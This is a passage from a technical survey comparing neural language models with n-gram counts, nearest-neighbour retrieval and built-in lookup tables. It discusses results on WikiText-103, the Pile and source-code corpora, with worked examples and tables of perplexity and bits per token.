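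In TinyStories, detecting the correlations between pairs of tokens takes about 3.4 times as much text when the context grows from four tokens to eight. With a vocabulary of 8,192, the number of possible contexts rises over the same range from about 5 × 10¹⁵ to 2 × 10³¹, and a count model needs examples of the contexts themselves, or at least of their endings.

Goodman's results fit this picture. With nearly 3,000 times as much text, a Kneser-Ney model benefited from only two or three more words of context. With the exponent for WikiText-103, the same increase would make a transformer's usable context about 70 times longer. The comparison is very rough because Goodman used different text and the theory has not been tested over anything like that range. Cagnetta and colleagues did not measure learning curves for n-gram models, so their claim about those models is still only an expectation.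 In Das and colleagues' experiment, though, infini-gram stopped improving at n = 4 on a similar amount of text from TinyStories.

If the theory is right, a transformer improves with more training text mostly because it can use longer contexts. Similarity still matters, because the theory assumes that the model generalises well within the context it can use. On the largest datasets that Cagnetta and colleagues used, that context was a few tens of tokens. They leave open whether this holds for models with trillions of training tokens and context windows of 100,000 or more.

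*Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) gives some reason for caution. It measures how the number of bits models need per character changes with context length. One 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained on less than a hundredth as much data as the large laboratories' models, but its results changed with context length in a similar way. By the formula for n*, its usable context should have been more than ten times shorter than theirs.

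### Combining cues in an unfamiliar context

Average scores don't show what a network does with a context unlike any in its training text. Bau and Andreas (2021), in *How Do Neural Sequence Models Generalize?*, tested this with contexts whose last word is very unlikely after the words before it, such as "After we ate the pizza, the pizza ate".

They considered two simple strategies. The local strategy predicts from the last word alone, as a model does when it backs off to 2-grams. The global strategy ignores the last word and predicts from the rest of the context, averaging over the words that would have been plausible in its place:

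P_global(w) = Σᵥ P(v | rest) × P(w | rest, v).

A network could also mix the two, either by averaging their probabilities or by multiplying them and rescaling to add up to 1. Suppose there are three possible next words. The local strategy gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the global strategy gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. With equal weights, averaging gives 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35. Multiplying the square roots of the probabilities instead gives 0.31, 0.38 and 0.31 after rescaling. Multiplication makes the second word the most likely because both strategies give it a moderate probability.

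Bau and Andreas trained GRUs and transformers on English, Finnish, Mandarin and artificial regular languages. The local strategy alone matched the networks' predictions well in English and the regular languages, while the global strategy was closer in Finnish and Mandarin. Combining the two strategies usually matched better than using either alone, and multiplying their predictions worked slightly better than averaging them. In several cases, the combination predicted a network's behaviour almost as well as a second network trained on the same data from different random starting weights.

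Multiplication is to be expected from a softmax. If the last word and the rest of the context each add a separate part to the context vector, each also adds a separate part to every token's score. The exponential then turns the sum of these parts into a product. Bau and Andreas prove a version of this for simple models with separate features for the two parts of the context, though they note that real networks may not have such features.

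A 5-gram model uses the last word and the three before it, so the networks differ from it in more than how far back they reach. Back-off would drop those three earlier words when the combination is new, whereas the networks kept using them.

The networks were small, and the English ones had trained on only 20,000 sentences. Bau and Andreas also chose the mixing weights using the same contexts on which they measured the fit, which slightly favours the mixtures. Nobody has explained why the languages differ. Word order and grammatical endings don't seem to be the reason, since Finnish and Mandarin differ greatly in both.

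### From short n-grams to longer ones during training

If usable context grows with training data, a network should resemble a short n-gram model early in training and a longer one later. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) found this pattern in more than 1,400 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The models had 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Most were transformers, but some were Mamba models or used RWKV, a modern recurrent design.

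Michaelov and colleagues took the log-probabilities that each checkpoint gave to about 78,000 words and compared them with those from n-gram models of the same training text, for n from 1 to 5. None of the test sentences occurred in the training text. Over the course of training, the checkpoints' predictions correlated most strongly first with single-word frequencies, then with 2-grams, and so on up to 5-grams. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, and it fell furthest in the largest models. All three architectures followed the same sequence. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities of two models trained on the same text in the same order correlated at 0.93 or higher, even if only one was a transformer.

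The researchers then tried to predict the checkpoints' log-probabilities from three quantities: the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and how close its word vector was to the average vector of the preceding words. Together, these explained up to 98% of the variation early in training, when the models were predicting little more than word frequency. The share later fell, but after the first steps of training it was never below half.

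A word's closeness to the context before it had an effect beyond what frequency and 5-grams explained. This closeness differs from learned similarity, which compares two contexts. A model that had only learned to favour words on the current topic would show the same effect.

A network's predictions can correlate strongly with those of a 5-gram model even if the network doesn't store 5-gram counts, because both predict the same language and should become more alike as they improve. The three quantities explained the least about the largest models late in training, when those models were also becoming better than the smaller ones at standard tests. The unexplained part could come from words more than four positions back, from learned similarity between contexts, or from both, since a 5-gram model uses neither.

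## Searching stored examples by learned vector and by exact match

A network's context vectors can also be used to search its training data. A program can store the vector of every training context with the token that came next, then find the stored contexts whose vectors are closest to that of a new context and check which tokens followed them. The vectors come from the same network with the same window, so any improvement in the predictions cannot come from using a longer context.

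### The nearest-neighbour language model

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, added such a search to a transformer without training it any further. They ran the transformer over its training text once and stored a pair for every token, consisting of the context's vector h(cᵢ) and the token wᵢ that followed. For a new context c, the program finds the k stored vectors closest to h(c), usually with k = 1,024, and gives a token v the probability

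P_near(v | c) = Σᵢ 1[wᵢ=v] exp(−dᵢ) / Σᵢ exp(−dᵢ),

where both sums run over the k neighbours and dᵢ is the squared Euclidean distance from h(c) to h(cᵢ). A token that followed none of the neighbours gets zero. The model therefore mixes this distribution with the transformer's own:

P(v | c) = λ P_near(v | c) + (1 − λ) P_network(v | c)

The best value of λ on WikiText-103 was 0.25. The first formula resembles attention, except that the search covers the whole training text rather than the current document.

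Suppose k is 3 and the model has just read the `i` loop header. The distances here are invented.

| Stored context | Next token | d | exp(−d) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The `j` header | `{` | 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.592 |
| The same header with `k` and `L` | `{` | 1.0 | 0.368 | 0.359 |
| The call `f(n--)` | `;` | 3.0 | 0.050 | 0.049 |

The search gives the brace a probability of 0.592 + 0.359 = 0.951. If the transformer alone gives it 0.80, the mixture gives it 0.25 × 0.951 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.84. The `j` header contributes most to the search result because its vector is closest, whereas back-off would give it no special weight.

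The search is less useful for the index variable. After `a[` in the `i` loop, the three nearest contexts might all come from loops over `j` and `k`. The store contains the actual tokens that followed those contexts, so the search would give `i` a probability of zero, and the mixture would lower the transformer's 0.80 to 0.60. That would increase the loss by 0.42 bits, while the better prediction of the brace reduced it by only 0.07.

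### Results on Wikipedia text

The transformer had 247 million parameters and had trained on the 103 million tokens of WikiText-103. Adding a store built from the same text reduced its test perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, or by 0.21 bits per word. On a collection of books, a similar model improved from 11.89 to 10.89, or by 0.13 bits. In both cases, the store contained only text the transformer had already trained on.

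Khandelwal and colleagues also tried mixing the transformer with two other models that make use of the training text. The validation results were:

| Added to the transformer | Fall in perplexity from 17.96 | Bits per word |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour search | 1.9 | 0.16 |
| An n-gram model | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| A transformer that had memorised the training text | 0.1 | 0.01 |

If the neighbours had helped only because they ended in the same few words, the n-gram model should have done nearly as well. The memorising transformer had the same design but was trained without dropout, which limits overfitting by randomly switching off parts of the network during training. It eventually predicted every training token perfectly, but its validation perplexity was 28.59. A network of this size can therefore store the whole training text in its weights, but training it to do so made its predictions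 for new contexts much worse.

Khandelwal and colleagues give five examples in which the search did much better than the transformer. In all five, the neighbours end in the same word as the test context, so shared endings clearly matter, but the earlier text determines which neighbour is closest. One test context describes a mushroom and ends "In age, it". The closest stored context describes another mushroom and ends "At maturity, it". The next word in both is "develops". The search gave it a probability of 0.031, and the transformer gave it 0.007.

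Another example is a sentence about people gathering "in both nations, as well as Turkey, to" honour the dead of the Gallipoli campaign. The training text has an almost identical sentence with "and indeed in Turkey, to". An exact match reaches back only to "Turkey" because the words just before it differ, even though dozens of earlier words are the same. The vector search gave the right next word a probability of 0.995, while the transformer gave it 0.025.

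Khandelwal and colleagues also trained one transformer on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and another of the same size on about 3 billion. The first had a test perplexity of 19.59 and the second 15.17. When the first transformer searched a store of all 3 billion tokens, its perplexity fell to 13.73, which is 0.14 bits better than the second transformer's. A store of 1.6 billion tokens was enough for the first to beat the second.

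This result favours the search partly because the store is so large. Even compressed to 64 bytes each, the 3 billion vectors take up about 190 gigabytes, while the transformer's weights take up about one. A larger network might have learned more from the 3 billion tokens, but the experiment did not include one.

### Is similarity easier to learn than prediction?

Khandelwal and colleagues infer that networks learn to recognise similar contexts more easily than they learn to predict the next word. Any English speaker knows that "Dickens is the author of" and "Dickens wrote" can be followed by much the same words, even if they can't name one of his novels.

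Their results are compatible with this but do not show that the search is the better predictor. Used alone, the search has infinite perplexity because it assigns zero probability to some tokens that occur. The best mixture on WikiText-103 still gave the transformer three quarters of the weight.

The search also used different vectors from the transformer's output layer. Each transformer layer has an attention part followed by a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. The output layer uses the result of the last feed-forward part, while the search used that part's input. Khandelwal and colleagues reached a validation perplexity of 16.06 by searching with the input vectors, but only 17.07 with the final vectors. Some of the benefit could therefore come from predicting from two different vectors rather than from using stored examples.

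In *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023) separated these effects by treating the store as a huge output layer and changing one feature at a time. An ordinary output layer has one vector per token of the vocabulary, whereas the store has about 5,000 per token on average. Their transformer, which used a smaller vocabulary of word parts, had a perplexity of 21.75 on WikiText-103, and adding the search lowered this to 19.10.

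Xu and colleagues then replaced the store with a second ordinary output layer, which they trained to predict the next token from the earlier vectors. Mixing its predictions with the transformer's gave a perplexity of 20.35. They estimated that this recovered 55% of the search's benefit without any stored examples. Giving the new layer several vectors per token brought no consistent further improvement. Enlarging the store did lower perplexity, which was still falling when the store contained the entire training text.

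Errors in the search also improved predictions. To save time, the search program compresses the vectors and looks only in the most promising clusters, so it misses some of the true neighbours. Perplexity was 19.17 with this approximate search and 19.74 with exact neighbours and exact distances. Xu and colleagues suggest that exact search overfits, because the store comes from the transformer's training text.

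Part of that difference came from how sharply the weights fall with distance. Dividing all distances by a constant called the temperature makes the weights more even. With a tuned temperature and the full store, exact distances worked better than approximate ones, as long as the neighbours came from the approximate search. Khandelwal and colleagues had likewise lowered perplexity from 16.5 to 16.06 by computing exact distances for neighbours found by approximate search.

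Xu and colleagues also tested and rejected other explanations, including that the search helps only because it is a second model to average with, or because it removes probability from unlikely tokens. *On Retrieval Augmentation and the Limitations of Language Model Training* (2023) rules out the softmax bottleneck as an explanation. This bottleneck is a limit on how many different distributions an output layer can produce from vectors of a fixed length. The paper proposes instead that training text often contains more detail than a prediction requires, and that networks trained on such text fail when the extra detail is missing.

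These results therefore only partly support the inference about similarity. The transformer's vectors contained information that its output layer did not use, but a second output layer could extract much of it. Stored examples account for the rest of the improvement. None of these experiments compares the difficulty of the two problems on a common scale, so the claim that one is easier remains a conjecture.

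### Where the search does not help

The search lowers average perplexity but makes many predictions worse. *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) examined a small GPT-2 model whose perplexity on WikiText-103 fell from 14.8 to 12.6 with the search. Only 42% of test tokens became more probable, while the rest became less probable, usually by a small amount.

The search did not improve the text the model wrote. Three English teachers and editors each compared 45 pairs of continuations and preferred the ones written without the search 51% of the time. As the generated text grew longer, the search's distribution spread out faster than the model's own. This may be because the program was searching with contexts the model had written, which differ from those in the store.

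A mixture with a fixed λ also wastes much of what the search finds. Xu and colleagues calculated that always choosing the better of the two predictions would lower perplexity from 19.2 to 14.2. No real model could do this perfectly, because it requires knowing the right token in advance.

Khandelwal and colleagues had expected the search to be most useful for rare patterns such as names and facts. Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, tested this with GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. When the right token occurred fewer than about 100,000 times in the store, the search gave it a lower probability on average than the model did. The difference was largest for tokens with fewer than 1,000 occurrences. Most of these rare tokens did not appear among the neighbours, because their stored vectors were scattered among those of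 other tokens. The search also brought no special benefit after rare three-token contexts.

These results are consistent with the examples about mushrooms and Gallipoli. "Develops" and "honour" are fairly ordinary words in unusual contexts, and Khandelwal and colleagues chose cases where the search had succeeded.

Nishida and colleagues also found that WikiText-103's standard test set shares much of its vocabulary with the training text. The search lowered perplexity on that test set from 14.37 to 10.74, or 0.42 bits per token. They then made a new test set from documents with many n-grams that occur only once in the collection. On this set, perplexity fell from 17.30 to 15.68, or only 0.14 bits per token. GPT-2's training text excluded Wikipedia, so even this smaller improvement may come partly from giving the model Wikipedia text.

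The search also helps stronger models less. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, used two stores, one of Wikipedia articles, news and reviews, and one of mathematics textbooks. The table gives perplexity per word on Wikipedia text.

| Model | No search | General store | Mathematics store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10.63 | 9.74 | 11.33 |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.70 | 9.32 | 10.37 |
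| Mistral-7B | 9.72 | 9.29 | 10.49 |

The general store saved 0.13 bits per word for Llama-2 and about 0.06 for the two newer models. The wrong store made all three worse. Accuracy improved slightly on many simple classification tasks but mostly fell on questions that required reasoning.

One question asked for an actor who had starred in *Stargate SG-1* and made a guest appearance in *Twin Peaks*. The search found actors from *Stargate SG-1* whose names fitted the context, but these actors met only one of the two conditions. Geng and colleagues then always included the right answer among the neighbours. For one set of factual questions, this reduced the perplexity of Llama-3-8B's answers from 113 to 9, but the model still answered only 46% of the questions correctly, up from 24%.

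### Mixing exact matches with neural models

Exact matching avoids any dependence on the network's vectors. Liu and colleagues used the same kind of mixture, with infini-gram's estimate in place of the nearest-neighbour one. They chose two values of λ, one for cases in which the matched ending had only a single continuation in the counted text and another for all other cases. With counts from 360 billion tokens of the Pile, they obtained these perplexities on the Pile's test set:

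| Model | Parameters | Alone | With infini-gram | Bits saved per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 22.86 | 13.58 | 0.75 |
| GPT-2 | 1.6 billion | 14.61 | 9.93 | 0.56 |
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | 14.08 | 10.79 | 0.38 |
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | 8.61 | 7.36 | 0.23 |
| GPT-J | 6.7 billion | 6.51 | 5.85 | 0.15 |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 5.83 | 5.06 | 0.20 |
| Llama-2 | 70 billion | 4.65 | 4.20 | 0.15 |

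Adding another 1.4 trillion tokens to the counts lowered the largest model's perplexity to 3.95, a total reduction of 0.24 bits. The two methods often predicted different tokens correctly. Where the Llama-2 models gave the actual next token a very low probability, infini-gram was still right more than 20% of the time, and about half the time if the matched ending had only one continuation.

### Why the benefit of counts varies so much

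In Khandelwal and colleagues' experiment, mixing in an n-gram model lowered perplexity by 0.2 points, a saving of only 0.02 bits. Infini-gram lowered the perplexity of Llama-2-70B by 0.45 points, but raw perplexities understate the difference between the two improvements. In bits, infini-gram's improvement is about nine times as large.

The most obvious difference is the amount of text. Khandelwal and colleagues used 103 million tokens of training text, and Liu and colleagues counted 3,500 times as many. Each time Liu and colleagues halved the text they counted, the benefit shrank by roughly the same amount. Nearly all of the benefit came from documents of the same type as the test text, so a large general collection helps mainly because it includes more documents of that type.

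The improvement also depends on whether the network has already trained on the counted text. GPT-Neo and GPT-J trained on the Pile, while GPT-2 did not. Infini-gram improved the largest GPT-2 model by 0.56 bits but a slightly smaller GPT-Neo by only 0.23. Much of GPT-2's improvement therefore probably came from access to unfamiliar kinds of text. GPT-J's 0.15-bit improvement is better evidence that a network fails to retain useful details of its own training text.

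Overlap with the test set may inflate these figures. Liu and colleagues removed a document from the counted text if at least 80% of its 13-grams also occurred in the test data, so a document that shared only a few paragraphs with a test document would have stayed. As a check, they tested Llama-2-13B on Wikipedia articles written after both collections were complete. Across five months of articles, simple mixing saved between 0 and 0.08 bits per token, compared with 0.30 on the Pile's test set with the same counts. Wikipedia is only one of the Pile's 22 sources, so the type of text may explain part of the gap.

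The largest improvement was on the Enron emails, where infini-gram lowered the perplexity of a model trained only on public-domain text from 15.71 to 4.85, a reduction of 1.7 bits. People often quote or forward earlier messages, so these emails probably contain many long matches even after filtering.

Within each model family in the table, larger networks benefit less from counts. But size can't explain why counts helped Khandelwal and colleagues' transformer so little. It had 247 million parameters, fewer than most of the networks Liu and colleagues tested, so we would expect counts to have helped it more.

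The mixing method sometimes has a large effect. A fixed λ gives a reliable match the same weight as an accidental one. For the new Wikipedia articles, Liu and colleagues also trained a separate program to choose λ for each token, based on the match's length and frequency. This raised the saving for April's articles from 0.04 to 0.26 bits, but for July's only from 0 to 0.04.

The two studies' results probably differ because infini-gram had far more text, some of it new to the networks and some of it overlapping with the test set. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. One study also used whole words as tokens and the other used word parts, so their savings per token are only roughly comparable.

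Counts can also beat vector search if they cover enough text. On the Pile's Wikipedia validation data, a 1.3-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 18.93 alone, 14.10 with nearest-neighbour search and 12.36 with infini-gram. Infini-gram searched at least 300 times as much text. This is practical because its index needs about a ninth as much space per token as Khandelwal and colleagues' compressed vectors.

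### Building n-gram tables into the network

The mixtures above combine the two predictions only at the end, so the network cannot correct a misleading count. Two designs from 2026 instead use n-gram tables inside the network.

Magnusson, Smith and Koh (2026), in *The COUNT*, turn the counts into part of the network's input. Their table lists common short strings of up to six tokens, along with the tokens that most often follow each one. The network looks up the endings of the current context in this table and computes

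f = (1/J) Σⱼ Σₖ S(wₖ | eⱼ) u(wₖ).

Here e₁ to e_J are up to six endings of different lengths, and the inner sum covers the eight highest-scoring next tokens for each ending. S is the token's stupid-backoff score, and u(wₖ) is its output vector. The network adds f to the current token's word vector before the first layer. After `--)`, for example, f might be mostly the brace's output vector plus a smaller amount of the semicolon's. The later layers can then use the rest of the context to select between the two tokens.

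Magnusson and colleagues trained transformers with 60 million to 1 billion parameters. An ordinary transformer needed 46–89% more computation to reach the same cross-entropy as one with a table, and 6–56% more to match its results on 74 test tasks. The largest table took up 797 gigabytes, but it was stored in ordinary computer memory, which is much cheaper than graphics processor memory. The 1-billion-parameter network still trained at 93–98% of normal speed.

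Adding a table's counts to the network's input improved general predictions more than mixing the same counts in at the output. Training a network with output mixing from the start was no better than adding the mixing after training. The counts are also easy to replace. When Magnusson and colleagues gave a quarter of the weight to a table built from mathematical, biomedical or legal text, the average loss on tasks in that field fell without further training.

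The largest table includes only strings that occurred at least 265 times in the Dolma 3 collection, so the improvement came from common short contexts, which a network should be able to learn without the table. However, the counts cover the whole collection of about 6 trillion tokens, more than 100 times the roughly 51 billion used to train even the largest network. Part of the table's benefit may therefore come from the extra text rather than from any weakness in how networks learn.

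Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, avoid this problem because their table, called Engram, contains vectors that the network learns from its own training text. A hash function turns the last two or three tokens into a row number in the table. Different strings can end up in the same row, so Engram uses eight hash functions for each length and joins the resulting vectors into one, e. A gate then determines how much of it to use:

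α = σ(norm(h) · norm(Ke) / √D)

Here h is the network's current vector at that position, to which attention has already added information from earlier tokens. K is a learned table of weights, norm rescales a vector to a standard size, and D is the number of coordinates. The network multiplies α by a second learned transformation of e, makes a small further adjustment, and adds the result to h. Exact matching therefore selects the row, and the wider context determines how much effect it has. In Cheng and colleagues' examples, α was large at the end of phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

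Cheng and colleagues compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters, used 3.8 billion of them per token, and trained on the same 262 billion tokens. To make room for Engram's table, they reduced the number of selectable experts from 72 to 55.

| | Without Engram | With Engram |
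|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on validation text (bits per token) | 2.357 | 2.340 |
| MMLU, questions from many academic subjects (% correct) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH, difficult reasoning tasks (% correct) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| Finding several facts in a long text (% correct) | 84.2 | 97.0 |

The cross-entropy fell by only 0.017 bits, but the test scores rose substantially. Cheng and colleagues argue that the table saves the early layers from recognising common phrases. The vectors in the fifth layer of the Engram model were most like those in about the twelfth layer of the other model. With fewer local patterns to handle, attention could be more useful for distant text. The Engram model still did better on long texts when they compared versions of the two models that had equal loss before training on long texts.

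Exact lookup can replace only some of the network's computation. In smaller experiments, the best results came from moving 20–25% of the parameters not in use for any given token from the experts to the table. With about 60% in the table, the advantage had disappeared.

### What learned similarity leaves out

These experiments suggest that networks are better at learning what kind of continuation fits a context than at storing each specific continuation. In one of Khandelwal and colleagues' examples, the context ends partway through a sentence about a singer's first appearance as Micaela in "Bizet's". A model can learn from many similar contexts about composers that an opera title comes next, but it can't infer from contexts about Verdi that the title here is *Carmen*. It has to store the connection between Bizet, Micaela and *Carmen* somewhere.

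Cheng and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they switched off Engram's table after training, the model kept only 29% of its score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, but 93% on a reading test whose answers depend on the text provided. Because the network had trained with the table, removing it probably exaggerates how much the network depends on it, but the loss was still much greater when the answer was a stored fact. Infini-gram helps larger networks less, which also fits, since they can store more such facts in their weights.

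Searching by learned vector only partly makes up for this. If a network gives two contexts similar vectors because it distinguishes them poorly, a search using those vectors will confuse them too. That may be why Nishida and colleagues found so few rare tokens among the neighbours. An exact search distinguishes any two different names, but it stops at the first word that does not match, as in the sentence about Gallipoli.

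When a loop uses a new name such as `rowIdx`, a search by learned vector could find similar loops that an exact search would miss, and a model could use them to predict the brace. But neither store would contain `rowIdx` as a next token, so the model would have to copy it from the current file to fill in the index after `a[`.

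## Experiments on source code

*On the Naturalness of Software* (Hindle, Barr and colleagues, 2012) applied n-gram models to source code and found it more predictable than English. The paper started from the observation that natural languages allow great complexity, but most of what people say is simple and repetitive, and it found that the same is true of programs. Since an n-gram model relies on exact repetition, code should suit it unusually well.

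Grammar explains only part of the repetition in code, and programmers also repeat themselves more than the language requires. Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu (2018), in *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, removed keywords, operators and punctuation from code, and punctuation and common function words from English, then counted repeated sequences in what remained. The frequencies of single words were roughly similar in the two, but pairs and triples of words repeated more in code.

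### New names, reused nearby

Counting is also harder in code because programmers have to name every variable, function and class they create, while writers of prose mostly use existing words. These names, called identifiers, make up almost 70% of the characters in code, according to Allamanis and colleagues.

*Maybe Deep Neural Networks are the Best Choice for Modeling Source Code* (Karampatsis, 2019) compared a large collection of Java with the One Billion Word Benchmark, an English collection of similar size. After words that occurred fewer than three times were dropped, the English vocabulary had 0.8 million words and the Java vocabulary had 6.5 million. Only 0.32% of the English test tokens were missing from the English vocabulary, while more than 13% of the Java test tokens were missing from the Java one.

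Most new names soon occur again. A local variable may appear ten times in one function and nowhere else in the world. A cache model exploits this by mixing the main n-gram model with a small one that counts only recent text:

P(w | c) = λ P_main(w | c) + (1 − λ) P_cache(w | c)

Once a loop has declared `rowIdx`, the cache can give that name a reasonable probability even if the training code never contained it, but it cannot help predict the name in the declaration itself, because the name is new there.

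### The first recurrent models

White, Vendome and colleagues (2015), in *Toward Deep Learning Software Repositories*, trained simple recurrent networks on 5 million tokens from 732 Java projects and tested them on 1.4 million tokens from 173 others. They replaced all numbers with one token. Names that occurred only once in the training code, and test names that never occurred in it, became a single "unknown" token. This left a vocabulary of 71,293 distinct tokens.

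| Model | Perplexity | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gram | 19.89 | 4.31 |
| 8-gram with a cache of the last 100 tokens | 12.22 | 3.61 |
| Recurrent network | 10.17 | 3.35 |
| Five recurrent networks averaged with the cached 8-gram | 7.85 | 2.97 |
| Recurrent network that keeps learning during the test | 3.60 | 1.85 |

The network beat the plain 5-gram model by 0.97 bits, but the 5-gram model with a cache by only 0.26. The cache recorded which single tokens had occurred recently, ignored their order, and had a weight of only 0.05 in the mixture. Even so, a name that makes up 5 of the last 100 tokens gets a probability of at least 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, which limits the loss to 8.6 bits, compared with 16.1 bits under a uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

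White and colleagues argue that a cache is just a look-up table and cannot recognise that two tokens play similar roles, whereas a network can. They are right, but the remaining 0.26 bits did not necessarily come from learned similarity, because the network could also use more of the earlier text in order.

A network with 400 hidden units that passed errors back through five steps did as well as one with 300 hidden units and 20 steps. This suggests that training over longer stretches brought little benefit, but the networks also differed in size, and a network can carry information over more steps than errors are passed back during training.

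The last row of the table is an unfair comparison. The network in that row continued to train on the test code after predicting it, which saved 1.5 bits, while the n-gram model had access to the new projects only through its list of 100 tokens.

*A deep language model for software code* (2016) compared LSTMs with simple recurrent networks on ten Java projects, including Ant, Cassandra and Lucene, which contained 6.1 million tokens, 81,213 of them distinct. The LSTMs did better, which suggested that they learned more easily when the models were large. Both kinds of network can learn which contexts are alike, so this result is more relevant to memory and training than to the difference between neural and n-gram models.

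### Counting at every level of a project

Hellendoorn and Devanbu (2017), in *Are Deep Neural Networks the Best Choice for Modeling Source Code?*, adapted the n-gram model to make better use of local text. Java projects consist of nested folders, and files in the same folder tend to use the same names. Their model keeps separate counts for other projects, each folder on the path to the current file, and the file itself.

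The model combines its estimates by starting with the most general one and repeatedly averaging the result with the next more local one. It skips any level where the context has not occurred. In an invented example, `i` follows `a[` 50% of the time in other projects, 30% in the current folder and 80% in the current file. The first average is (0.5 + 0.3)/2 = 0.4, and the second is (0.4 + 0.8)/2 = 0.6. The current file therefore has half the weight, however little text it contains. The model does this for each context length, then combines the results, also by averaging, from the shortest context to the longest.

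This averaging, a form of Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, worked better on code than Kneser-Ney smoothing. With n = 6, it needed 0.56 fewer bits per token than the Kneser-Ney 3-gram model used in earlier studies of code. Hellendoorn and Devanbu suggest that Kneser-Ney smoothing gives too little weight to long contexts, which are more informative in code than in prose. If a long context has occurred once, a discount of 0.75 leaves its only continuation with a probability of 0.25 before shorter contexts contribute, while averaging gives it 0.5.

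The training set had 16 million tokens from 107 projects, and the test set had 5.3 million from 38 others. For the comparison with neural networks, a single unknown token replaced every token that occurred fewer than five times in training, leaving a vocabulary of about 74,000. The models were tested in three settings. In the static setting, the main model learned only from other projects. In the dynamic setting, each model could also learn from test files it had already predicted. In the maintenance setting, the n-gram models had access to every file in the project except the one being tested.

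| Bits per token | Static | Dynamic | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-gram | 3.94 | 2.64 | 2.32 |
| 6-gram with file cache | 2.45 | 1.89 | 1.73 |
| 6-gram with nested counts and file cache | – | 1.70 | 1.41 |
| Simple recurrent network, 300 hidden numbers | 3.66 | 1.93 | – |
| LSTM, 300 hidden numbers | 3.22 | 1.84 | – |
| LSTM, two layers of 650 | 3.03 | 1.91 | – |

In the static setting, the larger LSTM beat the plain 6-gram model by 0.91 bits but lost to the cached 6-gram model by 0.58. In the dynamic setting, the nested model beat the best LSTM by 0.14 bits. Retraining a network for every file would have taken too long, so the maintenance column has no results for networks. The nested model scored 1.41 bits there, but it had more information about the project than any LSTM had.

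### The cost of unknown names

The scores above give a model credit for predicting "unknown" when the next token is a rare name. That prediction is of little use to a programmer who wants the name, and crediting it makes every model look better. When the vocabulary included all names, the plain 6-gram model's dynamic score rose from 2.64 to 5.54 bits, and the nested cache model's rose from 1.70 to 2.57.

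Hellendoorn and Devanbu repeated the comparison on the first million test tokens without giving the LSTM credit for unknown tokens. They counted each one as 17.63 bits, equivalent to a uniform guess over a vocabulary of about 200,000. This raised the LSTM's average to 3.93 bits per token, compared with 1.92 for the nested cache model. The LSTM was still better by about 0.23 bits on tokens in its vocabulary, but the nested model averaged only 0.72 bits on tokens outside the LSTM's vocabulary.

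From these figures we can estimate how much of the result comes from vocabulary. If u is the share of unknown tokens and L is the LSTM's average on the others,

17.63u + (1 − u)L = 3.93

0.72u + (1 − u)(L + 0.23) = 1.92.

The solution is u ≈ 0.13 and L ≈ 1.9. Names outside the LSTM's vocabulary made up 13% of tokens but contributed about 2.3 of its 3.93 bits. They therefore account for all of the nested model's large lead.

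A mixture of the two models averaged 1.25 bits per token. It used the nested model alone for unknown tokens, so its average on known tokens was about 1.3 bits, compared with 1.9 for the LSTM and 2.1 for the nested model. The two models evidently made different errors even on known tokens. Where the nested model needed 4 bits or less, the LSTM was better by more than 1 bit. The LSTM's average lead on known tokens was only 0.23 bits, so it must have done worse than the nested model on the harder ones.

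The 0.23 bits reflect the LSTM's longer reach as well as the benefit of learned similarity. The LSTM could use all the text it had read, in order, while the 6-gram model had only five tokens of context, plus whatever its local counts retained from more distant text. Chelba and colleagues separated the two effects on prose by giving an LSTM a short window, but these experiments on code include no such network.

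### The same three models on English and code

Casalnuovo and colleagues tested a 3-gram model, the same model with a 5,000-token cache, and an LSTM with 300 hidden units on several programming and natural languages. Each main collection had 12 to 20 million tokens, and they limited the vocabulary to 75,000 entries. The table gives the midpoints of their estimates of the number of bits saved on a typical token.

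| Language | Saving from adding the cache | Saving from the LSTM over the cached model |
|---|---|---|
| English | −0.21 | 1.47 |
| German | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Spanish | 0.59 | −0.04 |
| Java | 1.25 | 0.15 |
| C | 1.43 | 0.09 |
| Haskell | 1.49 | 0.27 |
| Ruby | 1.78 | 0.00 |
| Clojure | 2.01 | −0.04 |

In English, the cache didn't help and the LSTM helped a great deal, while in Java the cache provided most of the available improvement. The LSTM's gain over the cached model was about ten times as large in English as in Java.

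German and Spanish do not fit this contrast. The cache helped in both, and the LSTM was no better than the cached model, much as in Ruby and Clojure. Differences between the collections may explain this. The English text was a sample of the One Billion Word Benchmark, whose shuffled sentences make a cache less useful, although earlier work had also found no benefit from caches in English. The German and Spanish samples were web text. German also had 710,301 different tokens, nearly three times as many as English, so more of its words fell outside the vocabulary.

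The figures come from a statistical test that compares the whole distribution of losses, not from average cross-entropies, and they do not add up as averages do. The test is insensitive to large improvements on a minority of tokens. Suppose two models both need almost no bits for 70% of Java tokens, such as brackets and semicolons. If one model needs 2 fewer bits than the other for each of the remaining 30%, its cross-entropy is 0.6 bits lower, but the difference for a typical token is close to zero. The small gain in Java may therefore partly reflect how predictable most Java tokens are.

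### Building names from smaller pieces

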